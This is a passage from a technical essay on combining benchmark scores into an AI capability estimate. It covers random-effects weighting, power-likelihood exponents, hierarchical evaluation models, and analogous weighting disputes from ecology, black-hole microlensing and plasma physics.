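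yᵢ = C + uᵢ + eᵢ.

The sampling error eᵢ has variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance a single question would contribute. The term uᵢ is the benchmark's systematic error, which may come from misjudging its difficulty or from a type of task that happens to suit the system. The model treats the uᵢ terms as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², the between-benchmark variance.

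Variances of independent errors add, so the estimate has variance σ²/n + τ². Its precision is

1/(σ²/n + τ²) = (n/σ²) × 1/(1 + nτ²/σ²).

Let a stand for the ratio σ²/τ² (earlier formulas used the letter for a benchmark's slope). Then

precision = (n/σ²) × a/(a + n).

The factor n/σ² is the precision from sampling error alone. Raising a Gaussian likelihood to the power w multiplies its precision by w, so the random-effects model is equivalent to a power likelihood with exponent a/(a + n).

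The ratio a is the number of questions at which the sampling variance equals τ². A benchmark of that length has an exponent of one half. Longer benchmarks have lower exponents, and no exponent exceeds 1. The effective sample size, na/(a + n), approaches a as n grows but never reaches it, so no benchmark can contribute more precision than a/σ², which equals 1/τ². Wang and colleagues make the related point that when clinical trials are analysed with a hierarchical model (one with random effects at one or more levels), the current trial always keeps some minimum influence, however large the outside source.

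The table shows two values of a. For scores near 50% and a slope of 1, a = 20 corresponds to a between-benchmark standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and a = 1,000 corresponds to about 1.6 points.

| Questions | Exponent if a = 20 | Counts as | Exponent if a = 1,000 | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.57 | 9 | 0.99 | 15 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 14 | 0.95 | 48 |
| 200 | 0.09 | 18 | 0.83 | 167 |
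| 1,000 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.50 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 20 | 0.09 | 909 |

When every benchmark's size n is much larger than a, the exponents are close to a/n, which is inversely proportional to size, as in the 1/N rule of the xenon study. All benchmarks then have nearly equal influence. When every benchmark's size is much smaller than a, the exponents are close to 1 and the scores count at their stated precision. The choice between equal influence and stated precision therefore depends largely on the size of τ².

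The random-effects model differs from the 1/N rule on short tests. In a suite of 37 benchmarks with 1,000 questions each and one with 15, the harmonic-mean version of that rule gave the short test an exponent of 24. With a = 20, the model gives it an exponent of 0.57, and the short test has a little under half the weight of a long one.

For a given τ², each benchmark's exponent depends only on that benchmark. Adding a new benchmark doesn't change the other exponents, so this method avoids the objection that Cameron and colleagues raise to weighting by size. The analyst can also add benchmarks one at a time. Both advantages weaken when the analyst has to estimate τ² from the same benchmarks, because each new score then changes the estimate.

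### Estimating τ² from three benchmarks

The method of moments estimates τ² by comparing the observed disagreement with what chance would produce. In the running example, the precision-weighted average is 1.02. The squared distances of the three estimates from it, each divided by its sampling variance, add up to 27.1. With sampling error alone, the expected total is 2, one less than the number of benchmarks. Each unit of τ² would add Σp − Σp²/Σp to that expected total, where p is a benchmark's precision. For precisions of 1,600, 50 and 12.5 this is 121, so

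τ² = (27.1 − 2)/121 = 0.207.

| Benchmark | Sampling variance | Total variance | Exponent | Questions it counts as | Share of precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0006 | 0.208 | 0.003 | 30 | 38% |
| B | 0.02 | 0.227 | 0.09 | 18 | 35% |
| C | 0.08 | 0.287 | 0.28 | 14 | 27% |

The combined estimate is 1.45, close to the plain average of 1.5. Its standard deviation is 0.28, eleven times the one from stated precision. The ratio a is about 30 for A and 19 for the other two, because a single question contributes more variance in log-odds at A's score of 80% than at 50%.

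Three benchmarks are too few to estimate τ² precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.034 to 8.3. It contains every value of τ² at which the observed disagreement would be neither surprisingly large nor surprisingly small. At the lower end, the combined estimate is 1.34 with a standard deviation of 0.13, and at the upper end it is 1.50 with a standard deviation of 1.7. The capability estimate therefore changes fairly little across the interval, while its standard deviation grows about 13-fold.

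A Bayesian analyst gives τ a prior and averages over its possible values. A common choice is the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve centred on zero. Its scale reflects how much disagreement the analyst expects before seeing the data. The next table shows the results for three scales, with a flat prior on capability.

| Scale of the prior on τ | Posterior median of τ | Capability estimate | Standard deviation |
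|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.34 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.44 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 1.46 | 0.46 |

The choice of prior changes the standard deviation by a factor of three, so if an analyst reports only one of these rows, the result reflects the prior as much as the data.

Hunanyan and colleagues measured how strongly the data determine each quantity in a Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis. They changed the exponent on the likelihood by 1% up or down and recorded how much each posterior moved. In a data set on test coaching in eight schools, the posterior for the overall mean was roughly 150 times as sensitive as the one for τ. In 22 trials on preventing respiratory infections, the posterior for τ was about three times as sensitive as the one for the mean. For the eight schools, they also tried priors that allowed more or less disagreement, and how the posterior for τ responded depended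 heavily on the prior. This is only indirect evidence about small numbers of benchmarks, because changing the exponent is like adding patients to each study, not adding studies.

Results for other AI systems are better evidence about τ². Subtracting an approximate sampling error from the scatter around Zhu's capability scale leaves a variance of about 0.18. With that value and a slope of 1, the running example gives an estimate of 1.45 with a standard deviation of 0.26. The value of 0.18 is rough, so an analyst should treat it as the centre of a prior and not as a known constant.

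### Other routes to the same exponent

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, reach the same formula without mentioning several data sets. They assume that the observed data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that would fit the model. Bayes' rule normally conditions on the exact data. Miller and Dunson condition instead on the ideal data lying within some distance of the observed data, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The analyst does not know the distance, so it has an exponential prior with mean 1/α. The result, which they call a coarsened posterior, is approximately the ordinary one with the likelihood raised to the power

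1/(1 + n/α) = α/(α + n).

This is the random-effects exponent with α in place of a. The formulas agree because both add a variance that shrinks as 1/n to one that does not.

Their simplest example tests whether an experiment succeeds exactly half the time. They set α to 1,250 to tolerate a corruption of about two percentage points. If corrupted data have a success rate of 51%, the ordinary posterior rules out 50% as the data accumulate, while the coarsened posterior still favours it. If the rate is 56%, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened posterior also rejects 50%. Near a score of 50%, an α of 1,250 corresponds to a between-benchmark standard deviation of 1.4 points, compared with 11 points in the running example.

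The analyst chooses α by judging how much corruption is plausible, since a single data set contains little evidence about its own corruption. But the analyst can estimate τ², at least roughly, from the disagreement between several benchmarks. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that their posterior can be wider than necessary if there is less corruption than expected.

In clinical research the link between exponents and random effects is older. Chen and Ibrahim (2006), in *The Relationship Between the Power Prior and Hierarchical Models*, describe hierarchical modelling as the "gold standard" for combining studies and use it to justify the power prior. They consider an old trial with n patients and a new trial whose own treatment effect is the target. With a flat prior on the common mean and a fixed τ², they prove that the two methods give the same posterior only if the exponent on the old trial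 is

1/(1 + 2nτ²/σ²) = a/(a + 2n).

The 2 appears because the old and new trials' effects each vary around the common mean with variance τ². Chen and Ibrahim consider it desirable that the exponent falls as the old trial grows, because a historical study should not dominate merely by being large.

For benchmarks, the right version depends on what the analyst wants to know. Estimating the capability that all the benchmarks share requires the exponent a/(a + n). Predicting the result on a new benchmark requires adding another τ² to the variance, because the new benchmark will have its own deviation. In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.28 for the shared capability but would be 0.53 for the capability estimate from a new, very long benchmark.

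These results require a fixed τ². Pawel and colleagues extend the comparison to an unknown exponent, which usually has a Beta prior. They show that this prior is equivalent to a prior on relative heterogeneity, the share of a study's total variance that comes from real differences between studies. The implied prior on τ² therefore depends on how precise the old study was, which they call "unnatural" from the perspective of hierarchical modelling.

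In the running example, suppose an analyst uses one benchmark to predict the result of another and gives the first benchmark's exponent a uniform prior. The median exponent is one half, which by Chen and Ibrahim's formula corresponds to a τ of s/√2, where s is the first benchmark's standard error. The analyst has therefore implicitly assumed a typical disagreement of 0.018 if the first benchmark is A, and 0.20 if it is C. A is the longer test, but that is no reason to expect its makers to have judged its difficulty eleven times more accurately. Putting the prior on τ itself avoids this problem.

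### What an exponent cannot represent

When τ² is unknown, no fixed set of exponents reproduces the random-effects posterior exactly. Averaging over τ² mixes narrow bell curves with wide ones, so extreme values of capability are more plausible than under a single bell curve with the same standard deviation.

The two approaches differ more when the analyst compares AI systems. Suppose two systems have equally precise scores on A, and A's only flaw is its assumed difficulty. The error then shifts both capability estimates by the same amount and cancels in the difference, so A's estimate of the gap between the systems has a standard error of 0.035. If the analyst applies A's exponent of 0.003 to each system separately, that standard error rises to 0.64. This treats the shared error as two independent errors and discards most of A's information about which system is better. An explicit model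 can include one error term per benchmark, shared by all systems, and another for each combination of system and benchmark, which does not cancel.

Like giving every benchmark equal influence, the basic random-effects model gives a benchmark more weight if its makers split it. With τ² held at 0.207, publishing A as two tests of 5,000 questions would raise its combined share of the precision from 38% to 55% and lower the estimate from 1.45 to 1.33. Adding a level to the model solves this problem, but only if the analyst knows that the tests are related. The new level gives the two halves a common error, so together they cannot contribute more than the limit for one source.

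The model also assumes that the additional error terms are interchangeable, meaning that before looking at the scores, the analyst has no reason to expect one benchmark to deviate more than another or in a particular direction. According to Wang and colleagues, the performance of hierarchical models depends on this assumption and on the prior on the heterogeneity. If all the benchmarks overstate capability by the same amount, they will agree and τ² will not reflect the error.

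### Hierarchical models of AI evaluations

AI evaluators have been slow to adopt hierarchical models, although machine-learning researchers have used them for a decade. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) compared two classifiers, programs that sort data into categories, by analysing their results on many data sets jointly. The joint analysis had a lower estimation error than averaging the results on each data set separately.

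*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a more general method, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. It describes evaluation results as repeated attempts nested within questions, questions within benchmarks, and benchmarks within broader domains, with several AI systems taking the same tests. Its simplest model is a random-effects model with a binomial likelihood. The number of correct answers in each domain depends on that domain's log-odds of success, and these log-odds come from a common bell curve.

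They applied it to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers to 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The system scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. A plain average over all the questions is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning. The statistical model's overall estimate is midway between the two domains, as the formula for the exponent predicts when both domains are long and differ greatly.

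The uncertainty of that estimate is less convincing. Luettgau and colleagues give the standard deviation between domains a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which makes values above 0.2 unlikely. The two domains are 1.8 apart, a standard deviation of about 1.3. Two domains are too little data to outweigh the prior, so the most probable value after seeing the data is only about 0.35, and the overall estimate looks more certain than it should. The same prior gave the smallest standard deviation in the running example's table, 0.15. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from the priors before fitting a model, which would expose the problem if the analyst expected domains to differ substantially.

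Their other examples add more levels. One compares two AI systems on four benchmarks grouped into two domains, so each benchmark's estimate moves slightly towards the average for its domain. Another uses GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for AI agents, with about ten attempts at each task. Most systems either passed every attempt at a task or failed every one. A binomial model that gives similar tasks the same success rate cannot reproduce this pattern. A beta-binomial model, which draws a separate success rate for each task from a Beta distribution, predicted the data better.

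The data an analyst needs depends on which levels they want to model. Separating the variation between repeated attempts from the differences between tasks requires records of individual answers. The *HiBayES* software reads these from the logs of Inspect, the institute's evaluation program. The simpler models need only the numbers of correct answers and questions for each benchmark, which an analyst can recover from a benchmark summary that includes the question count.

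These models do not place a system on a capability scale, however. A low score on a hard benchmark and a low score on an easy one look the same, and differences in difficulty add to the variance between domains. An analyst who has difficulties and slopes from other systems' results could combine the two approaches:

probability of a correct answer = logistic(slope × (C + u − D)),

with a binomial likelihood for the number of correct answers and a bell curve with variance τ² for u. This model handles perfect scores without adjustment, gives long benchmarks a limited influence and needs no exponents.

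*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a follow-up that uses the same software, compares hierarchical Bayesian models with three simpler methods: ordinary confidence intervals, resampling of questions and resampling of whole groups of questions. The hierarchical models gave less biased estimates on question-and-answer benchmarks. On an agentic benchmark, their estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from resampling groups. This stability doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, since a strong prior also keeps a wrong estimate from moving.

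Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show how variance accumulates across three levels of an evaluation: scenarios (such as retail or insurance), tasks within each scenario, and repeated attempts at each task. Their formula for the variance within a scenario is the same as Miller's for repeated runs, and they apply it again with scenarios as the units. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the correct standard error was 0.073, but treating the 400 attempts as independent gave 0.025.

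They also report results for Qwen-3.8-27b on five business scenarios of about 100 tasks each. Its success rates ranged from 46% to 64%, with standard errors of 3 to 4 points. The method of moments gives a between-scenario standard deviation of 5.6 points. Including this variation changes the overall success rate only from 50.8% to 51.5%, but nearly doubles its standard error, from 1.5 to 2.9 points. Even with five scenarios, the between-scenario standard deviation is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 21 points.

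At the estimated value, doubling the number of tasks in every scenario would reduce the standard error from 2.9 to 2.7 points, while doubling the number of scenarios would reduce it to 2.1.

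## When the choice of weights changes the answer

Weighting benchmarks by size makes sense if unequal size is a source of error. Cameron and colleagues tested this with simulated data, where they knew the right answer. Two analyses of real measurements, one from astronomy and one from plasma physics, help show when different weights change the result.

### An ecosystem with a known answer

The simulated ecosystem is a short set of equations that tracks carbon in vegetation, roots and soil over 2,048 days. Cameron and colleagues added random noise to three of its outputs: the daily exchange of carbon with the air, the carbon in vegetation and the carbon in soil. They used Bayes' rule to recover six of the model's parameters from these data. Each data set had 2,048 points in the balanced experiments, but in the unbalanced ones the vegetation data had only six points, spread over the whole period.

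They also introduced two faults. They removed the roots from the model they were fitting, so it lacked a process that had shaped the data, and they multiplied the soil measurements by 0.8.

| Fault | 2,048 points in every data set | Vegetation data cut to six points |
|---|---|---|
| None | Parameters and predictions correct | Still centred on the truth, but less certain |
| Model without roots | Predictions close to the data, some parameters confidently wrong | Predictions drift away from the six points |
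| Soil data 20% too low | Predictions close to the data, some parameters confidently wrong | Predictions drift away from the six points |
| Both | Not tested | Predictions drift further away |

When there was no fault, the estimates stayed centred on the true values even when each of the other two data sets outnumbered the vegetation data by 341 to 1. The only drawback was wider uncertainty from having less data.

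Balanced data hid both faults. In the model without roots, for example, the fit compensated for the roots' share of the carbon by more than doubling the rate at which vegetation dies and is replaced. The predictions matched all three data sets, so an analyst who did not know the truth would have called the calibration successful. Cutting the vegetation data to six points made the fault visible, because the fit then followed the two large data sets and missed those six points.

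Cameron and colleagues then allowed for systematic error in the model. For each data set, they replaced the model's output with

β₀ + β₁ × output,

and estimated β₀ and β₁ along with the other parameters. They did not tell the model which fault was present. In all three unbalanced experiments with a fault, the predictions for vegetation moved much closer to the truth, and the wider uncertainty now generally covered the data. Most parameters improved too, but the estimate for soil decomposition moved further from its true value. A straight-line correction is a crude description of a missing root system. The researchers note that more flexible corrections exist, but these can separate a model's errors from its parameters only if the analyst already knows a good deal about the errors.

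### The experiment they did not run

Cameron and colleagues argue against reweighting, quoting a warning from fisheries research that analysts "cannot weigh their way out of a misspecified model". But none of their ten experiments used reweighting, so their case rests on the argument that the information in one data set cannot depend on the size of another.

Exponents of 6/2,048 on the two large data sets would have given all three about equal influence, as in the balanced experiments, but with much wider uncertainty. Judging by those experiments, the predictions would probably have moved back towards the six vegetation points. The parameters would probably not have improved, because they were, if anything, closer to the truth in the unbalanced experiments. The wider uncertainty might still have made the wrong parameter values less misleading.

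This difference between predictions and parameters matters for benchmarks because capability is a parameter. An analyst has some reason to equalise the benchmarks' influence if the goal is a model that fits all of them reasonably well, but the simulation provides no reason to do so if the goal is to estimate capability accurately.

### A warning sign that needs no known answer

In practice, analysts do not know the true parameters, so Cameron and colleagues looked for a sign of the problem that analysts could detect without them. They kept the vegetation data at six points and repeatedly doubled the other two data sets, from 8 points to 2,048. After each fit, they measured the typical distance between the model's predictions and the true values.

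With a correct model, more data reduced the error on all three outputs. When the model left out the roots, the error on vegetation started to rise once the other data sets had more than 32 points each, while the errors on the other two outputs kept falling. The threshold of 32 is specific to this model and these data, but the rise is the warning sign. It also appeared when the researchers compared the predictions with the noisy simulated measurements instead of the true values.

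But they made that second comparison only for the faulty model, and the mismatch could rise slightly for a correct model too. When the other data sets are tiny, the fit can follow the noise in the six points, which makes the mismatch too small. As the other data come to dominate the fit, the mismatch grows to the normal size of the noise. A rise is therefore evidence of systematic error only if it takes the mismatch clearly above that level.

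### One dark object, several masses

In 2011, a dark object passed in front of a distant star. Its gravity made the star look brighter for a time and slightly shifted the star's apparent position, an effect called microlensing. Telescopes on the ground recorded the brightness, and the Hubble Space Telescope recorded the position. Astronomers need both to calculate the object's mass:

mass = θ/(κπ).

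Here the angle θ sets the size of the shift in position, and π (not the usual constant) is the microlensing parallax, measured from the effect of the Earth's motion on the brightness data. The constant κ is 8.14 milliarcseconds per solar mass. A milliarcsecond is about a four-millionth of a degree.

*An isolated mass gap black hole or neutron star* (Lam, Lu and colleagues, 2022) estimates an object's mass from measurements of a star's brightness and position. The team had more than 100 times as many brightness measurements as position measurements. The two kinds of data implied different directions for the object's motion relative to the star, so the team fitted them in two ways. When every measurement counted equally, the estimated mass was 3.79 times the Sun's, which would make the object a black hole. When every data set counted equally, the estimate was 2.15 solar masses, and a neutron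 star became slightly more likely than a black hole.

Neither fit described all the data. The first left errors of about half a milliarcsecond in the star's position, and the second left errors of about 3% in its brightness. The change in mass came almost entirely from the parallax, which doubled from 0.12 to 0.24, while θ hardly changed. The position data barely measure the parallax themselves, but once they had equal influence they set the direction of motion, and the estimated parallax depends on that direction.

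A second group, led by Kailash Sahu, analysed almost the same Hubble images and reported a mass of 7.1 solar masses in the same year. Mróz, Udalski and Gould (2022), in *Systematic errors as a source of mass discrepancy in black hole microlensing*, traced the disagreement to a bright star very close to the one both groups were measuring. Its light had distorted the brightness data, which Mróz and colleagues corrected by reprocessing the images with a sharper reference image. They also found signs of a systematic error in the positions measured by Lam's team, but no strong evidence of one in those from Sahu's group.

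In *A re-analysis of the isolated black hole candidate*, Lam and Lu (2023) then found the mistake in their own earlier work. The bright neighbour pulls the measured position of the fainter star towards itself. They had measured the star's position with one computer program and estimated the neighbour's pull with another. The programs handled the images differently, which made the correction two to three times too small. The error was about one milliarcsecond, similar to the shift they were trying to measure. The pull also grew stronger as the magnified star faded, so it distorted the measured change in position over time.

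The table gives the masses from the competing analyses, in multiples of the Sun's mass.

| Analysis | Position data | Weighting | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam and colleagues | Original | Each point equal | 3.8 ± 0.6 |
| Lam and colleagues | Original | Each data set equal | 2.2 ± 0.6 |
| Mróz and colleagues | From Lam's team | Each point equal | 4.2 ± 0.8 |
| Mróz and colleagues | From Lam's team | Each point equal, with an extra error term | 5.0 ± 1.1 |
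| Mróz and colleagues | From Sahu's group | Each point equal | 7.9 ± 0.8 |
| Lam and Lu | Corrected | Each point equal | 6.0 ± 1.1 |

Under the same weighting, replacing one team's positions with the other's changed the estimated mass by 3.7 solar masses. Changing the weights moved it by only 1.6 solar masses, and in the wrong direction. Lam and Lu report that their old equal-weight result differs from the new one by more than three standard errors. Equal weighting made the estimate worse because it gave more influence to the smaller data set, which contained the more serious error.

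The extra error term in the fourth row is a variance that Mróz and colleagues added to every position measurement and estimated from the data. It resembles the between-benchmark variance τ², except that it applies to individual measurements. Adding it moved the estimate towards the later values and widened its uncertainty, but a gap remained. Such a term treats the measurement errors as independent, whereas the neighbour shifted most of the later measurements in the same direction.

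Sahu's group had also given the positions more influence than the published error bars implied. According to Mróz and colleagues, Sahu's group did this by enlarging the error bars on the brightness data until they matched the observed scatter. Unlike a weight based on the number of points, this adjustment was based on evidence that the error bars were too small. Sahu's group also had better positions, so the difference between the two results may not be due to the weighting alone.

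Sahu, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *OGLE-2011-BLG-0462*, confirmed that the object is a black hole and estimated its mass at 7.15 ± 0.83 solar masses. They used three more sets of Hubble images and subtracted the neighbour's light from each image separately. They attribute most of the remaining difference from Lam and Lu's value to the treatment of the neighbour. The exact mass is still not settled. *The Galactic Black Hole mass distribution* (2026) adopts 7.15 in its survey of known black holes, while *A Search For Stellar-mass Black Holes Via Astrometric Microlensing II* (2026) quotes both values.

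### Two spectra of similar size

In the plasma study by Nakano and colleagues, the choice of weights made little difference. The study used two spectra, one with 292 points that mainly reflects the plasma's ions and one with 215 points that mainly reflects its electrons. Switching from equal weights to weights based on the number of points changed the details of the posterior distributions, but the estimated charge of the ions was still well determined.

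This was a mild test, because the switch raised the first spectrum's share of the weight only from 50% to 58%. The spectra do give noticeably different electron temperatures, densities and velocities when fitted separately, and a larger change in their relative influence had a large effect. Nakano and colleagues normally scale each spectrum to the same total intensity before comparing it with the model. When they scaled the two together instead, the ion spectrum dominated because its signal was stronger; the number of points had little effect. The fit then no longer reproduced the electron spectrum, and the results resembled those from the ion spectrum alone.

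### When the weights matter

A simple formula accounts for much of this. Suppose two benchmarks give capability estimates y₁ and y₂, and the first has a share w of the total weight. The combined estimate is

C = wy₁ + (1 − w)y₂.

Changing the share by Δw moves the estimate by Δw(y₁ − y₂), so the estimate moves a lot only if the weights change substantially and the benchmarks disagree. In the xenon study the weights changed a great deal, but the data sets hardly conflicted. In the plasma study the spectra conflicted, but the weights by number of points were nearly equal. In the microlensing analysis the weights changed a great deal and the data conflicted seriously.

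Benchmarks always disagree a little by chance, so an analyst needs to know how large a shift chance could produce. If sampling error is the only error, no weighted average has a smaller variance than the precision-weighted one. Its error must then be uncorrelated with the gap between it and any other weighted average, since otherwise adding or subtracting some of that gap would make it more precise. It follows that

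variance of the shift = variance of the other average − variance of the precision-weighted average.

In the running example, the variance is 0.0112 for the plain average and 0.0006 for the precision-weighted average. If sampling error were the only error, the shift between the two averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.10. The actual shift, from 1.02 to 1.50, is 4.6 times as large. Sampling error almost certainly cannot explain it, so the choice of weights matters here because at least one benchmark has an error that its standard error leaves out.

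The formula applies only to estimates of a single number. In models with several parameters, changing the weights can affect a parameter indirectly, as it did the microlensing parallax. A large shift also does not show which source is wrong. A rule based on size would have treated the ecosystem experiments with biased soil data and the case of Lam's team alike, although the error was in a large data set in the first and mainly in the small one in the second.

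An estimate that changes little under different weights can still be wrong, because reweighting cannot reveal an error that all the benchmarks share. Similarly, the balanced ecosystem experiments show that a model with enough adjustable parameters can fit all its data well and still be wrong.

### Running the diagnostic on benchmark scores

An analyst could use the method of Cameron and colleagues to look for systematic error in benchmark scores. The analyst would hold the short benchmarks fixed, increase the length of the long one, A, in steps, and check whether the combined estimate predicts the short benchmarks' scores less and less well. This requires only the summaries, not the answers to individual questions, because raising A's likelihood to the power n/10,000 has the same effect as using a test of n questions with the same score.

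In the running example, the system scored 50% on both B and C. The table shows what the combined estimate predicts for them as A grows.

| Questions A counts as | Capability estimate | Predicted score on B | Predicted score on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.66 | 51% | 44% |
| 50 | 1.59 | 50% | 42% |
| 200 | 1.44 | 46% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 1.19 | 40% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 1.02 | 36% | 29% |

The gaps between predicted and actual scores grow steadily once A counts as more than 50 questions. If sampling were the only source of error, they should grow a little and then level off at about one standard error, which is 3.5 percentage points for B and 7.1 for C. With A at full length, the prediction is 14 points too low for B (four standard errors) and 21 points too low for C (nearly three). The gap for B passes two standard errors when A counts as about 430 questions. Beyond that, A's extra questions mostly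 narrow the estimate around a value that is inconsistent with B's results.

The exponents here are for testing the model, and the analyst need not keep any of them in the final estimate. If the answers to individual questions are available, using random subsets of A's questions would be a more realistic test, because A's score would then vary by chance as it would on a shorter benchmark.

The diagnostic detects a conflict but does not identify its source. If the analyst held A's weight fixed and increased the weights of B and C instead, the predictions for A would get worse in the same way. Results from other AI systems can help narrow down the source. If predictions for B are too low for nearly every system, the difficulty assigned to one of the benchmarks is probably wrong. If they are too low for only one system, that system may be unusually good at B's type of task or unusually bad at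 A's. If they are too high for one system, its developer may have trained it on A's questions.

While A grows, the analyst should fix the difficulties and slopes at values from an earlier fit to other systems. If the model re-estimates them at every step, it can adjust B's apparent difficulty to fit whatever A implies, and the warning sign would disappear.

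## How a reported uncertainty comes to be counted twice

A test for conflict between benchmarks relies on their stated errors. An analyst can get those errors wrong by counting the same information twice, even if the benchmarks are sound. If the same answers count twice as evidence, the score gets too much weight and the posterior is too narrow. If the analyst allows for the same source of error twice, the score gets too little weight. Either mistake can also shift the combined estimate.

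Squaring a likelihood has the same effect as entering the score twice, so any exponent above 1 counts some evidence more than once. In the running example, the harmonic-mean rule gives C an exponent of 2.39, which cuts its standard error from the published 0.283 to 0.183. If the published figure is right, a nominal 95% interval based on C alone would then contain the true capability only about 80% of the time.

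An exponent below 1 allows for the same error twice if the standard error already includes that error, though it cannot duplicate evidence.

### Size in the standard error and again in the weight

When sampling error is the only error, a score on n questions has precision n/σ², where σ² is the variance a single question contributes. The 1/N rule multiplies this by H/n, where H is the harmonic mean of the benchmarks' sizes, leaving H/σ², which doesn't depend on n. The rule therefore discards the part of the reported uncertainty that depends on size, rather than counting the uncertainty twice.

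The two uses of size can also reinforce each other. If an analyst multiplies inverse-variance weights by the number of questions, a benchmark's influence grows with n². In the running example, this would raise A's share of the weight from 96% to 99.9%.

A less obvious problem arises when the standard error already includes an error that more questions would not reduce. If the variance is σ²/n + τ², where τ² is the between-benchmark variance, the 1/N rule gives a precision of

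(H/n) × 1/(σ²/n + τ²) = H/(σ² + nτ²),

which falls as n grows. Adding τ² has already limited the influence of long benchmarks, and the exponent limits it again. The table shows the effect on the running example, where A, B and C on their own give estimates of 1.0, 1.6 and 1.9, with τ² at its estimated value of 0.207.

| Errors included | Exponents | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Estimate |
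|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | None | 96% | 3% | 1% | 1.02 |
| Sampling error | 1/N rule | 24% | 38% | 38% | 1.57 |
| Sampling error and τ² | None | 38% | 35% | 27% | 1.45 |
| Sampling error and τ² | 1/N rule | 0.5% | 24% | 76% | 1.82 |

In the last row, C's 50 questions have three-quarters of the weight and A's 10,000 questions have almost none. An analyst could accidentally produce this result by applying size weights to standard errors that someone else had already widened to allow for disagreement between benchmarks.

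### What an error bar describes

Physicists who work from published summaries have faced a related ambiguity about what an error bar means. In *Inference of Chemical Model Parameters given Partial Information*, Najm, Berry and colleagues (2013) distinguish the scatter of repeated measurements from the uncertainty that remains in the fitted curve or value after all the measurements have been used.

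Suppose a paper reports an average of 80 from five measurements, with an error bar of 2. If 2 is the standard deviation of the measurements, the standard error of the average is 2/√5, or about 0.9. If 2 is already the standard error, dividing it by √5 counts the five measurements twice and gives the result five times its proper weight. The opposite mistake, treating a standard deviation as the standard error, gives the result a fifth of its proper weight.

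*w2d error bars*, a set of course notes from the University of Edinburgh, points out that machine learning researchers do not always say what their error bars mean. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces a checklist under which authors should state whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and which sources of variability it covers.

The checklist also calls for the number of standard deviations that the bar represents. In Wang's example from HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, the standard error at a score of 50% is about 4 percentage points, while the technical report for the Llama 3 models gives 95% intervals of about 7 points on either side. An analyst who entered 7 points as the standard error would give the score about a quarter of its proper weight, assuming the interval is correct.

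### Rebuilding the missing data

Because the xenon team had only values and error bars, it adapted a method called data-free inference, which reconstructs what the missing data could have been. As Najm and colleagues describe it, the procedure has four steps:

1. Propose an invented data set.
2. Fit the model to it and calculate the summaries that a publication would have reported.
3. Keep the data set if those summaries agree with the published ones.
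4. Repeat many times and pool the posteriors from the data sets that were kept.

With K data sets, the pooled posterior is proportional to

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K)^(1/K).

The K data sets are alternative versions of one experiment, so the analysis would count that experiment K times without the exponent 1/K.

Najm and colleagues tested the method on simulated ignition times for a mixture of methane and air. They fitted a simple reaction model to 11 points, discarded the points, and kept the best-fit values of two parameters and the 5% and 95% limits on each. From these, the method recovered a joint posterior very close to the original, including a strong correlation between the two parameters that the summaries did not include. It did so even though the invented data sets had 8 points each instead of 11, which suggests that the number of points matters little here, probably because the method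 can adjust the noise in the invented data until the parameters are as uncertain as reported.

*Data free inference with processed data products* (Chowdhary and Najm, 2016) extended the method to error bars on a model's outputs, which is the form of the xenon data. *Inference of reaction rate parameters based on summary statistics from experiments* (Khalil, Chowdhary and colleagues, 2017) applied data-free inference to published rates of a reaction between hydrogen and oxygen.

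### Two corrections for size in the xenon study

Searching through synthetic data sets is slow, so the xenon study uses a shortcut. For each experiment, the team draws 100 synthetic data sets from bell curves centred on the published values, with variance βs², where s is the published error bar and β is an adjustable factor. The team averages the 100 log-likelihoods, which has the same effect as the exponent 1/K, and fits the model to that experiment alone. It tries 20 values of β and keeps the one for which three standard deviations of the fitted curve most closely match the published error bar. It then combines the five experiments and applies the 1/N weights.

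The study does not discuss how β depends on the number of points, but its equations imply an answer in a simple case. The following derivation is new here and is not a result from the study. Suppose the model is linear with p parameters, the prior is flat and all N points have the same error bar s. When the noise variance is βs², the variance of the fitted curve, averaged over the points, is βs²p/N. More points average out more of the noise, while more parameters let the curve follow more of it. Setting three standard deviations of the curve equal to the error bar gives

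9βs²p/N = s², so β = N/(9p).

Each point then has precision 1/(βs²), and the N points together have

N/(βs²) = 9p/s².

Tuning β has already removed the effect of the number of points on the precision. The 1/N rule then multiplies this precision by H/N, which gives 9pH/(Ns²), so a data set with twice as many points has half the influence.

The table applies these formulas to the sizes of the five fuel data sets, assuming that all have the same error bar and that each determines two parameters, as in a straight-line fit. It expresses influence as the number of independent points with the published error bar that would carry the same information.

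| Points in the data set | β | Influence after tuning | Influence after tuning and 1/N weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.44 | 18 | 34 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 18 | 27 |
| 16 | 0.89 | 18 | 17 |
| 32 | 1.8 | 18 | 9 |
| 104 | 5.8 | 18 | 3 |

The smallest set has 13 times the influence of the largest. The real data sets differ in their error bars and in how many parameters they determine, so these figures show only the effect of size.

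The 1/N weights and the tuning of β each suit a different meaning of the error bars. If the bars describe scatter between independent measurements, a set's total precision grows with N, and the 1/N weights equalise the sets without any tuning. If the bars describe uncertainty in the final curve, as the study assumes, tuning β is enough. Using both corrections penalises a data set for being large.

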